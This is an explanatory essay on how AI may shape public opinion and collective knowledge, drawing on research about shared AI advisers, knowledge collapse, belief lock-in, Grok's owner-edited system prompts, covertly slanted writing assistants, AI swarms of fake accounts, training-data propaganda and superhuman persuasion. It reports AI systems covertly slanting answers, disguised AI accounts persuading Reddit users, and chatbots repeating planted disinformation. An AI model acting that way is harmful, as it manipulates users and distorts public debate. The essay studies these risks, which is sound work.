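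Simulations in which LLMs play the people are cheaper but less convincing. In *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, Grisold and Schneider (2026) simulated 50,000 group discussions and found that a neutral chatbot had more influence in groups of similar people than in mixed ones. They suggest that, without the chatbot, similar people would have reinforced each other's views.

However, LLMs may converge more readily than people do. Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, had 25 LLM agents with different assigned opinions discuss contested topics for ten rounds. In 98 of 108 comparisons, the agents' opinions became less varied when they were in a group than when they were alone. But even when agents saw only their own earlier replies, their opinions lost 44% of their variance on average, so a simulation can show opinions converging even when no agent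 has influenced another.

### When many voters rely on one advisor

Small influences can also add up without people talking to each other, because a vote combines their judgements. Voting works best when people's mistakes differ. Condorcet's 18th-century jury theorem makes this precise for questions with two possible answers, one of them correct. According to *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026), the theorem assumes that every voter is equally likely to be right, that this chance is better than even, and that voters decide independently. Under these assumptions, the chance that a majority of an odd number of voters is right rises towards 100% as the group grows.

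Suppose 101 residents vote on whether the driving charge would cut traffic, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98% of the time, because their mistakes mostly cancel out. Now suppose some residents instead follow an AI advisor that is right 90% of the time.

| Residents who follow the advisor | Average voter is right | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 98% |
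| 5 | 61% | 99% |
| 20 | 66% | 93% |
| 50 | 75% | 90% |
| 101 | 90% | 90% |

With 20 followers, the other 81 residents still decide for themselves. When the advisor is right, only 31 of them need to be right for the majority to be right, which almost always happens. The advisor is wrong 10% of the time, and then 51 of the 81 must be right, which happens only about a third of the time. The majority is therefore right in about 90% + 10% × 0.33 = 93% of cases.

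When many voters follow the advisor, each of them becomes better informed, but the electorate as a whole makes more mistakes. A survey of individual voters' knowledge would show only the improvement. A few followers help, because they add accurate votes but are too few to decide the result when the advisor is wrong.

Karge gives a limit on how much influence a large electorate can withstand. Let d be a voter's probability of choosing the right answer minus the probability of choosing the wrong one, when voters decide for themselves. In this example, d is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If each voter's chance of following the advisor is below d ÷ (1 + d), a large enough electorate will almost certainly be right even if the advisor is wrong. Here the limit is 0.2 ÷ 1.2, or a one-in-six chance.

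These figures may overstate the harm from AI, because real voters were never independent. They already watch the same channels and follow the same parties, so their majority would be right less than 98% of the time even without AI. The result also depends on how accurate each resident's own judgment is. If each of the 101 residents had only a 55% chance of being right, their independent majority would be right about 84% of the time, and they would do better by all following the advisor. The theorem applies only to questions with a correct answer, such as whether the charge would cut traffic.

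Asking several chatbots helps if they make different mistakes. If three chatbots make mistakes independently and each is right 90% of the time, all three will be wrong on only one question in a thousand. If they share all their mistakes, they will all be wrong on one in ten. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that users cannot tell when the chatbots are all right from when they are all wrong.

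Some disagreement is normal even among good advisors. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that if someone asked 20 independent advisors, each right 90% of the time, at least two would take each side on about 61% of questions, although the majority would almost certainly be right. If a panel disagrees much less often than this, the questions may be easy or the advisors may be making the same mistakes.

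Current models do share some errors. Fadel and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 LLMs which found that models, especially the more accurate ones, give the same wrong answer far more often than chance would predict. But Grok and Perplexity often disagreed when they checked the same posts on X, so their errors on current events do not overlap completely.

### Could good advice stop people from learning?

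In the jury example, the advisor's accuracy stays the same however many people follow it. But AI advice depends on knowledge that people gather and share, and they may have less reason to do so if AI answers their questions.

Before chatbots, a resident who wanted to know what the driving charge would cost her might have read about how such charges work, learned something about traffic in general, and perhaps explained it to neighbours or on a local forum. Now a chatbot can tell her the cost. She saves time and may get a better answer, but her neighbours learn nothing from her.

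Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) build an economic model of this in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. In their model, people need general knowledge, such as how road charges affect traffic, and knowledge of their own situation, such as how often they drive into the centre. Their effort to learn produces both, but they make it only to understand their own situation, because their individual contribution to general knowledge makes almost no difference to them. As AI gives better advice about individual situations, people make less effort to learn and add less to general knowledge.

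General knowledge also goes out of date, so it needs constant renewal. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, describe the process with a simpler equation:

next year's knowledge = this year's knowledge − what goes out of date + what people add

Suppose 10% of a city's general knowledge goes out of date each year and its residents add eight units a year. The stock of knowledge settles at 80 units, where it loses eight and gains eight each year. If AI advice halves what people add, the stock settles at 40. But people get less use from facts about their own situation when they lack the general knowledge to interpret them, so a smaller stock gives them even less reason to learn. They may then add fewer than four units a year, and the stock falls further. In the full model by Acemoglu and colleagues, the stock can eventually reach zero, which they call knowledge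 collapse.

The model also implies that more accurate AI helps people up to a point, beyond which they lose more from weaker general knowledge than they gain from better advice. Kallel and El Louadi complain that social media posts misrepresented this result as showing that greater accuracy is always worse.

Collective knowledge would collapse only if people cut their effort sharply as AI improved. According to the Stone Center's research summary *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), knowledge would shrink but not disappear in professions with mandatory training. The basic model also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. In another version, where AI generates some useful data of its own, the worst outcome is a low level of knowledge rather than none.

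The best evidence for the mechanism comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, the number of questions fell by about a quarter relative to similar platforms and to regions where access to ChatGPT was restricted. A study of Wikipedia, cited by Acemoglu and colleagues, found that people read and wrote less on subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute.

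Kallel and El Louadi object that nobody has measured how much people reduce their effort, although the whole result depends on it. They add that programmers may still be doing the same reasoning in private chats or company wikis. This is only a partial answer, because other people cannot read those chats, even if an AI company can train on them. Still, the fall on Stack Overflow is evidence that programmers share less publicly, not that they know less.

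Their other main objection is that AI does produce general knowledge. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, has given all biologists results they can build on, and Kallel and El Louadi see comparable contributions in mathematics and weather forecasting. AI can also make knowledge easier to share, for example by helping a doctor write up a difficult case. If these contributions outweigh the learning that AI discourages, general knowledge will grow. This seems more likely in science than in local politics, where someone still has to attend council meetings to find out what happens there.

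In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins criticises the model for replacing each generation with an identical new one. The generations never overlap, so older people cannot pass on what they know in person.

A distinctive prediction of the model is that AI advice will eventually get worse in fields where people have stopped contributing. Kallel and El Louadi found no evidence that the whole cycle has yet happened across a society.

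### Fewer visits to news sites

News organisations employ people to gather and publish news, so they depend less on volunteers than Stack Overflow does. But many need visitors to earn money, and people have less reason to visit if an AI summary has already answered their question.

Google searches sent a third fewer visitors to publishers worldwide in November 2025 than a year earlier, according to data from the analytics company Chartbeat reported in *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025* (Tobitt, 2026). The University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%* reports that 280 media leaders surveyed in 51 countries expected search traffic to fall by a further 43% within three years. AI search tools do not make up for the loss, since they sent publishers about 96% fewer visitors than traditional Google searches, according to a 2025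 report cited by the Columbia Journalism Review.

Some publishers have already cut back. The UCLA Anderson Review reports that Business Insider lost 55% of its search traffic between April 2022 and April 2025 and cut 21% of its staff. Vox Media began selling parts of its business in May 2026 and blamed the "decimation of search traffic".

TechCentral.ie's *AI search results have publishers on the back foot to maintain audiences* (2026) acknowledges that it is uncertain how much of this is due to AI. Business Insider's decline is measured from before ChatGPT existed. Tobitt also reports that search traffic was only 21% lower than in May 2023, so it must have risen before it fell. The one-third figure is measured from November 2024, when a US presidential election probably brought news sites more visitors than usual.

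Political reporting may also have lost fewer readers than other kinds. Briefly's *AI Is Still Hammering News Sites, Google Search and Social Referrals Plunge* quotes Nic Newman of the Reuters Institute, who wrote that Google had largely kept its AI summaries out of searches about hard news. TechCentral.ie reports that the summaries were affecting lifestyle publishers most. Even so, a newspaper whose recipes lose readers may have less money for its political reporters.

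Chartbeat's figures in Briefly's *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* show that search traffic fell by 60% for small publishers and 22% for large ones. Visits made directly or through emails and apps partly offset the loss. If the invented city's only newspaper closed, a chatbot could still explain how driving charges work elsewhere, but it could not report a councillor's private deal with a toll company that no journalist had uncovered. Its answers about the council would also rely more on the council's own press releases.

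### Could AI narrow what people know and say?

Knowledge could also become less varied without shrinking. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) refers to growing evidence that AI encourages people toward the same ideas and forms of expression. Tsirtsis and colleagues cite one study in which AI made individual writers' stories more creative but the stories as a group less diverse, and another that found people's language changed after LLMs became popular.

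People can use similar wording and still hold different beliefs. A supporter and an opponent of the driving charge may both use AI to write to the council, and their letters may share the same polished phrases but reach opposite conclusions. The similarity matters more if AI also suggests which points to make. If every letter discusses traffic and air quality and none mentions night-shift workers, the council may overlook those workers. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) relates this to agenda-setting, in which the information people can easily find influences which issues they consider important.

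Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, argues that the narrowing could reinforce itself. LLMs learn from very varied text but tend to produce what is most typical of it. This is usually helpful, since most people want the standard answer. But if typical knowledge becomes much easier to get than unusual knowledge, people may stop looking for the unusual kind and include less of it in what they write. Later models and readers then have a narrower range to learn from. Peterson uses the term "knowledge collapse" for this loss of variety, whereas Acemoglu and colleagues use it for the complete loss of general knowledge.

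*RAG Collapse* (2026) gives an example of how this could happen even if people do their own writing. A journalist asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and writes an article about the films it lists. Software that detects AI-generated text would not flag the article, but a chatbot that later searches the web for the best films would find its own list. Writers who rely on the same top search results can cause a similar problem, but AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

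When researchers repeatedly trained AI models on their own output, the models gradually lost the rarer parts of their original data. Unlike these models, people can notice that an answer is wrong and look elsewhere. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes Collins and colleagues' simulation of Rogers' paradox, in which copying takes less effort than learning firsthand but leaves a population no better off, because the copied knowledge goes out of date. The paradox remained when the simulation included an AI that learned from the population, but disappeared when people could override the AI and learn for themselves after copying had failed.

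Peterson's argument also holds only if AI eases access to typical knowledge more than to unusual knowledge, which is not obvious. A resident could ask a chatbot about a forgotten toll scheme in another country and get a summary of reports in a language she cannot read. But she would have to suspect that such a scheme existed, and people who accept the first answer will rarely ask further.

### Could models lock in beliefs that they helped to create?

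AI companies train models partly on what users write and prefer, and earlier models have already influenced those users. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that this loop could lead a whole population to settle on false beliefs that are hard to change.

The cause is double counting. Suppose a resident guesses that the driving charge would cut traffic by 30% and mentions this to a chatbot. The company trains its next model on many such conversations, and the new chatbot tells her that the figure is about 30%. She takes this as independent confirmation and becomes more confident. The company then trains another model on her more confident messages, although neither she nor the company has any new evidence.

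In the mathematical model, one AI and a number of users all try to estimate the same quantity. Users make new observations of their own in every round, so they ought to approach the truth. But each user also gives the AI's estimate some weight, and the AI gives some weight to each user's. A weight of 1 means counting the other's belief as much as one's own. The population locks in to a false belief if:

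number of users × AI's weight on each user × each user's weight on the AI > 1

With 100 users and both weights at 0.1, the product of the three numbers equals 1. If the product is higher, confidence from the loop grows faster than real evidence can arrive, so early errors become permanent. In the simulations, beliefs approached the truth when the product was 0.9 and settled on a false value in every run when it was 1.1.

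Having hundreds of millions of users doesn't necessarily make lock-in almost certain. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. Suppose an AI did the same, so that all its users together counted only as much as one person. The product would then equal the weight each user gives the AI, and lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than themselves. The model also assumes that nobody corrects for the double counting. Fact-checking, and anything AI learns independently of people's opinions, would work against lock-in.

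The researchers also simulated 100 people with an LLM. The simulated people repeatedly consulted an AI "authority" that, unknown to them, got its views from the group. On all four topics, their opinions converged near one end of the scale. This is weak evidence about real people, because LLM agents lose much of their variety even when they talk to nobody.

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. On their main measure, the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages began to decline faster, or to grow more slowly, after each of three model updates. But over the whole period, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. Among the most active users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates,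 but only two results were statistically significant.

The researchers call this early-stage evidence and do not know why variety fell after the updates. People may have started using the new versions for different tasks. The ideas people mention to a chatbot are also an imperfect guide to what they believe, and less variety does not mean their beliefs are false.

How often companies retrain their models may matter too. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models a single AI that learns from a population's beliefs and feeds them back. If the AI updates slowly enough, some ways of weighting people's beliefs reliably improve what the population learns across a broad range of situations, but if it updates too quickly, none do. Separate AIs that learn from nearby communities or particular topics improved learning in every situation the researchers considered.

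An AI company could test the lock-in hypothesis more directly than outsiders can. It could train one version of a model on recent conversations with users and another without them, and randomly assign people to use one version or the other through several rounds of retraining. It could then compare how varied and how accurate the two groups' beliefs become.

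## Who could steer public opinion through AI?

An AI system can acquire a slant unintentionally, but its owner can also add one on purpose. The best-documented cases come from xAI, because its chatbot Grok replies publicly on X, where anyone can compare its answers.

### Owners and their instructions

For several hours on 14 May 2025, Grok kept bringing up the conspiracy theory of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about other things. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes a baseball podcast asking for a player's statistics, and Velez and colleagues mention a conversation about sinus treatments. Grok told one user that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address "white genocide", according to SpaceDaily.

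xAI said that someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning. The change had bypassed the company's review process, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports. xAI promised to publish its system prompts, tighten its reviews and monitor Grok around the clock. It had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February, The Decoder (2025) notes. If xAI's account is right, one employee could change what Grok said to everyone who used it on X.

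Other changes that summer were deliberate. In June, Grok told a user that right-wing violence in the United States tends to be deadlier than left-wing violence, which several studies support. Elon Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. By 8 July, its instructions were to assume that some information from the media was biased, according to Fortune (2025). According to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025), when Musk disliked Grok's answer that misinformation was the greatest threat to Western civilisation, the answer changed to low fertility rates, one of Musk's concerns.

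The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how *The New York Times* measured the effect of these instructions. The newspaper gave Grok the system prompts that xAI had used at different times and asked it 41 political questions. Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 when given the May instructions, but named the left when given those from early July. The 11 July instructions moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions, mainly those about government and the economy, though its answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left. A version that xAI sold to businesses without these instructions was much more neutral.

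System prompts are therefore a fast, cheap but clumsy way to steer a chatbot. They did not fully override what Grok had learned in training, and one of the July versions led it to praise Hitler, for which xAI had to apologise. Changing the training might work better and would be harder for outsiders to detect.

### A slant that nobody would notice

An instruction can slant a chatbot's answers on a subject that the instruction doesn't mention. Tsirtsis and colleagues found an example in "Explain this post", an X feature in which Grok adds context to other people's posts. Using the instructions that X had published, they had Grok explain 78 posts about abortion, half of them pro-choice and half pro-life. They generated five explanations per post, each containing three one-sentence claims, for a total of 1,170 claims. Another AI model judged which side each claim supported.

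When the post was pro-choice, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post's position and 10% opposed it. When the post was pro-life, most of the claims supported its position and 4% opposed it. After statistical adjustment, Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one (95% credible interval 9 to 38).

X gave Grok four guidelines for these explanations. The researchers removed them one at a time and traced the slant to the third, an instruction to offer "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives" ("based" is internet slang for unafraid of disapproval). Without that guideline, the slant was no longer statistically significant. Whoever wrote it may not have been thinking about abortion.

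The audit covers one subject and a small set of posts, and the researchers did not test whether the explanations changed readers' minds. A claim that supports one side can also be true. But the audit does show that an ordinary user would find such a slant much harder to notice than a reply about South Africa in a conversation about baseball. Someone who asks for an explanation sees three plausible sentences, and the pattern appears only when somebody compares hundreds of them.

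Velez and colleagues found in a field experiment that hidden arguments in ordinary chatbot use have little effect. They argue that a company that wanted to change many minds would therefore have to persuade people openly, which regulators could more easily control and customers would be more likely to resent. But a company could also slant its help with a subject that the user has already chosen.

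### Writing assistants

People who write about politics with AI give it an opportunity to steer their views. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested this early on with GPT-3 in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an assistant that suggested how to continue their text. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

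People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely to argue for it as people who wrote alone, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The two assistants shifted survey answers by about 0.2 standard deviations each, in opposite directions.

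Some participants probably accepted suggestions just to finish quickly, since the assistant most influenced the posts of people who wrote fastest. But it also influenced people who took four to six minutes, and participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text. Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant, and 30% of those who disagreed, said its suggestions were unbalanced.

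Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for people's opinions before the writing task, so they could not track how individuals changed. A later study by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues did ask beforehand. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the study's two experiments, which had 2,582 participants in total. In the first, people wrote about standardised testing in schools, and an assistant that favoured such tests moved their opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Another group read the same arguments as a list before writing, and their opinions moved less, so the information alone does not explain the whole effect.

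The second experiment measured people's opinions weeks before they wrote, and covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. People who wrote with the assistant again moved towards its side, while those who wrote alone did not move.

The researchers told some participants beforehand that the assistant was biased and told others afterwards. Neither warning reduced the shift in opinion, though the researchers had expected warnings to help. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that "nothing helped". About three-quarters of the people who used the assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

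A warning might fail because the AI's suggestions arrive before people have worked out what they think. *Reactive Writers* (2026) draws on interviews with 19 people and an analysis of 1,291 writing sessions with AI. Writers spent much of their effort reading suggestions and deciding whether to accept them, and they often developed an idea the AI had introduced. They still felt in full control because they could edit anything. Naaman now writes down his own thoughts before he asks AI for help.

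The opinions of people who accepted no suggestions also shifted, but this finding is less certain than the main result because people chose whether to accept suggestions. Those who refused them all may have differed from the rest in other ways.

The shift in the first experiment was about as large as the effect of one overt conversation on opinions about universal basic income in Velez and colleagues' study. The two studies covered different issues, and nobody knows how long a writing assistant's effect lasts or whether it grows with use.

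People may leave a slant in text that AI writes for them. For *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave their views on political proposals, and an AI model wrote paragraphs on their behalf. The researchers asked them to edit each paragraph until it reflected their opinion. They changed only 23% of the paragraphs, mostly in minor ways. Many paragraphs may have needed no changes, but someone who slanted the AI's writing would face few corrections from its users. The slant could then reach readers who never use AI and spread further through their social networks.

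### Governments

A government can influence what AI systems say without running one. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on "woke AI" that allows federal agencies to buy only LLMs that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order doesn't cover what companies offer the public, and companies can partly comply by disclosing documents such as system prompts. But a company that wants federal contracts may find it simplest to change the model that everybody uses. Officials also have to decide what counts as neutral, and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideology.

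China controls public chatbots much more directly. Rules that took effect in 2023 require them to uphold "core socialist values". The political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and foreign models 145 questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models refused to answer far more often, and their answers tended to be shorter and less accurate.

People can notice a refusal and ask another chatbot, if they have access to one. An incomplete answer is harder to recognise, especially for someone who has heard only the official account. Developers outside China can retrain the Chinese models whose weights are public. Perplexity did this in early 2025, releasing a version of DeepSeek's R1 trained to answer questions on subjects censored in China.

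### Advertisers

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, for users on its free and cheapest paid plans. It said it would label the ads, keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers and not let advertisers influence those answers. It also said it would not show ads near conversations about politics. Anthropic announced the same month that Claude would stay ad-free.

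If companies keep such promises, an advertisement beside an answer has no more power than one beside a search result. Paid influence within the answer itself could be more powerful. In an experiment with 179 people, Brian Tang and colleagues built a chatbot that worked product recommendations into its replies. Participants had trouble spotting the advertising and rated the replies with unlabelled advertisements more highly. When they learned about the advertisements, they found them manipulative and intrusive.

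These were advertisements for products, and people may be more alert to promotion of a party or policy. The main risk to public debate may come from issues in which an advertiser has a commercial interest. If a toll company in the invented city could pay for favourable mentions, a resident who asked an AI how to get to work might hear how much time the driving charge would save her.

### Imitating a crowd

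Covert campaigners can use AI to run fake accounts without owning a chatbot. In *Science* in January 2026, Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues warned of "malicious AI swarms", groups of AI agents that maintain separate identities, remember earlier exchanges and coordinate with little human supervision. Repeated text often exposed older networks of fake accounts. Agents in a swarm could each write differently, join a community gradually and adjust to how people respond.

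A swarm would persuade people mainly by making an opinion look popular. Suppose a resident is 50% sure that the driving charge would hurt shops, then reads ten posts from strangers who say a similar charge ruined a shop they knew. If she is 1.5 times as likely to see each post when charges hurt shops as when they don't, ten independent posts multiply her odds by about 58 (1.5 to the tenth power), and she should become 98% sure. But if one operator wrote all ten posts, and would have written them whether or not charges hurt shops, they should not change her mind.

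This makes false majorities hard to counter with arguments. The resident can look for a flaw in a single argument, and someone else can answer it, but no counterargument shows that ten apparent people are really one. Even if she rejects the argument in every post, she may conclude that most of her neighbours oppose the charge and keep quiet about her own support, which would make the false majority look more real.

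The *Science* article warns about what the technology could do and does not document a swarm that has changed public opinion. The covert operations in OpenAI's first report on them reached hardly any real people. But AI has made such work cheaper. Morgan Wack and colleagues studied a website with links to Russia that began using AI to write its articles. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and people in a survey experiment found them as persuasive as the earlier ones. The researchers did not measure whether the site changed its actual readers' views.

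The University of Zurich's Reddit accounts show that disguised AI can persuade people who are already in a discussion, but the accounts worked separately and did not pretend to be a majority. A swarm would also have to get past the platforms' checks on new accounts and compete with everybody else for attention. It could matter most in a small community, such as a local forum, where twenty accounts can look like general agreement.

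### Writing for the machines

Propagandists can also publish text in the hope that chatbots will repeat it. A network of pro-Russian websites known as Pravda publishes millions of articles a year, although few people visit the sites. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested ten chatbots on false claims the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers.

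Maxim Alyukov and colleagues found much lower rates when they tested four chatbots. Only 5% of answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to websites linked to the Kremlin, usually with a note that the source was disputed or unverified. These references appeared mainly in answers about claims that reliable sources had hardly covered. The researchers concluded that gaps in available information explained the results better than successful manipulation of the models.

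The two tests are partly compatible. NewsGuard asked about claims that the network promoted, so it measured what happens when people ask about a false story, not how often they would come across one. Propaganda of this kind probably works best on new or obscure subjects that journalists haven't yet written about. Such subjects could become more common if local newspapers close.

A government that controls its own media may have more influence on models than a foreign network of little-read websites. Hannah Waight and colleagues found text from Chinese state-coordinated media in LLM training data. Commercial models also gave more favourable answers about China's institutions and leaders when asked in Chinese than in English. The Chinese government may not have written any of this text with AI in mind.

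### What holds them back

Competition limits owners most when customers can tell that something is wrong. People who found Grok's remarks about South Africa absurd could switch to another chatbot the same day. Businesses seem to want neutrality, or at least xAI thought so when it sold them a version of Grok without its political instructions. But competition does little to prevent a slant that users like or do not notice.

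Whether outsiders can expose this kind of steering depends on what they can examine. Tsirtsis and colleagues could trace the slant on abortion to a single guideline only because X had published its instructions. They could not have traced a slant to a change in training this way, although comparing a model's answers over time might still reveal that something had changed.

Exposing a slant also does not force a company to act. Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that slants like those they found are probably legal in the European Union. The EU's AI Act classes a system as high-risk if it is intended to influence votes, but a tool for improving or explaining posts has a different stated purpose. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess risks to public debate, but the researchers think it also falls short.

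Damage to a company's reputation can be costly, especially if the company sells its models to banks and hospitals. People running a covert campaign have much less to lose, since they can abandon one set of accounts and start another. A company's employees may also refuse to take part, or may tell journalists, but the May 2025 episode shows that changing a system prompt may need only one willing person.

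### When leaders have rivals

Letting rival persuaders answer each other does not always bring a society closer together. Kunievsky's *Polarization by Design* (2025) uses an economic model to examine what division of opinion political leaders would want if AI made persuasion cheap.

In the simplest version, one leader holds power and can choose between two policies, but needs the support of at least half the public. The leader's preferred policy can change from one period to the next. Shifting public opinion costs money, and a large shift costs disproportionately more than a small one.

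Suppose 35% of residents in the invented city support the driving charge. The mayor does not want it this year, so she already has the majority she needs. But there is a 50% chance that she will want it next year. Say that getting her way is worth 100 units to her, and that moving opinion by x points costs:

100 × (x ÷ 20)²

If she does nothing now, she has a 50% chance of having to raise support by 15 points next year at a cost of 56 units, so her expected cost is 28. If she raises support to 40% this year, she pays about 6 units now and has a 50% chance of paying 25 next year, for an expected total of about 19. She therefore pays to build support for a policy she currently opposes.

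A lone leader either leaves public opinion as it is or moves it closer to an even split, where a small push is enough to change the majority. Kunievsky calls this the "polarisation pull". In simulations over many periods, cheaper persuasion led leaders to intervene from a wider range of starting opinions and to reach an even split sooner. But cheaper persuasion does not make every step larger. If its cost halved in both years of the example, the mayor's best first move would still be five points.

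The result can reverse when two opposed leaders take turns in power. An even split is now dangerous, because the next leader can change the majority just as cheaply. The current leader may prefer to build such a large majority that overturning it would cost the rival more than the policy is worth. Kunievsky calls these positions "semi-locks". In the example, moving opinion by 20 points costs as much as getting one's way is worth, so the semi-locks are 20 points either side of an even split. Cheaper persuasion moves them further out:

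| Cost of persuasion, compared with the example | Largest shift worth paying for | Support for the charge at the semi-locks |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 points | 30% or 70% |
| 25% | 40 points | 10% or 90% |
| 10% | 63 points | None |

As persuasion gets cheaper, rivals can at first have a reason to seek broader agreement. Once it is cheap enough for a rival to overturn even unanimous public opinion, the simulations return to an even split. A leader may also find it too expensive to reach a semi-lock, a level of agreement that is harder for a rival to overturn, so competition does not guarantee agreement at any cost of persuasion.

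Polarisation here means only that opinion on one issue is close to 50-50. The model does not include hostility between groups, and people in a city split evenly over a driving charge may still get along well. The model also leaves out most of what could limit leaders' influence over opinion. Leaders always succeed if they pay enough, the opposition cannot campaign until it takes office, journalists never expose anyone, and public opinion never changes on its own.

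An even split also appeals mainly to leaders who expect to change their minds. A party that has wanted the same policy for decades has much less use for a divided public, and would do better to win a lasting majority. Parties have held such steady positions on many of the issues they campaign on hardest. The model applies better to leaders whose positions shift with circumstances, and to a time when persuasion is far cheaper than it is now.

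## Could AI become far more persuasive than any person?

Kunievsky's model includes a case where persuasion is so cheap that a leader could overturn unanimous public opinion. No AI system today comes close to that, but several people who study AI expect it to become much more persuasive than any human.

### What would count as superhuman persuasion?

In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) calls AI persuasion superhuman if it is meaningfully better than the best humans in several important respects. Linch's examples of the best humans include Bill Clinton in face-to-face politics and Zhou Enlai, the first premier of Communist China, in diplomacy. The definition does not require an AI that can hypnotise people, and it excludes crude threats and bribes.

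The term covers at least three abilities, which could arrive years apart.

| Ability | Humans to beat | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a mind in one conversation | Champion debaters, professional canvassers | AI is ahead in text, but only level with coached debaters when held to their speed and length |
| Influencing someone over months | A close friend, a spouse, a trusted adviser | No direct comparison |
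| Shifting a whole public | The most successful politicians and founders of movements | No known case |

An AI could also be more persuasive than any person and still be far from able to convince anyone of anything. In the contest with champion debaters, the AI did clearly better, but about half of the people who initially opposed its position did not support it afterwards.

### How the early predictions have fared

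In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, described a range of "persuasion tools", including chatbots, software that tests political messages, and coaches that tell a person what to say. He expected the tools to improve gradually and defences against them to improve too. He gave a 5% chance that these tools would prove a more important problem than AI alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

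Persuasive chatbots have since arrived. Coaching has been less impressive. An AI coaching tool improved elite debaters' results by only about one point, though it did not advise them during the conversations. Kokotajlo also thought powerful tools would probably leave the world with fewer and stronger ideologies, but nobody has shown that this is happening.

Beth Barnes argued in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) that time spent with an AI might matter more than its skill. She described three systems and estimated the chance that each would become possible at least a year before AI could make strategic plans over long periods:

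| System | What it would do to about half of its users | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Highly competent persuader | Make them trust it above all other sources for days, despite a warning that it may lie | 15% |
| Companion | Influence their opinions, after some months, as much as a charismatic and opinionated partner would | 30% |
| Assistant | Become their preferred adviser on things they cannot check, and filter their news | 30% |

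Barnes called these numbers "very made-up". Many people now have AI companions or ask chatbots whether a news source is reliable, which resembles parts of the last two descriptions. But no study has compared a companion's influence with a partner's, and no known system meets the description of the highly competent persuader. The order of events may also differ from the one she worried about. In December 2026, after new evidence about how fast AI was speeding up AI research, Linch wrote that superhuman persuasion seemed somewhat less likely to arrive before that research was fully automated.

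In October 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI would be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", in a post that Tadepalli reproduces. This has largely come true for short text conversations, but not for the other two abilities. *Slightly super persuasion will do* includes the guess that superhuman mathematics and programming will come long before superhuman persuasion, and so far that looks like the better forecast for persuasion in the broad sense.

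### Reasons to expect much stronger persuasion

AI is already faster than people and can draw on a wider range of information, which let it out-argue the human debaters. No human can close that gap by practising, and it should grow if models become more knowledgeable.

Developers could also train models directly to persuade. Barnes calculated that $100 million would cover about 30 million ten-minute conversations, paying people $20 an hour to talk with an AI and report their opinions. The reward model in the levers study was trained on 56,283 conversations, about 1/500 as many, and still made small open models noticeably more persuasive.

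Researchers can easily ask what someone thinks right after a conversation, but a persuader usually wants a lasting change. In the contest with debaters, most of the AI's effect had faded after ten months, so a model trained on immediate answers might become very good at producing agreement that doesn't last. Waiting for later answers slows training, but a company with millions of regular users could wait. Barnes expected long-term data to become easier to collect once people talked to AI regularly.

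The trust a chatbot earns on everyday questions can also carry over to politics. Its operator could exploit this by keeping the chatbot accurate on everything a resident of the invented city can check, such as bus times, and slanting only its answers about things she can't check, such as the likely effects of the driving charge.

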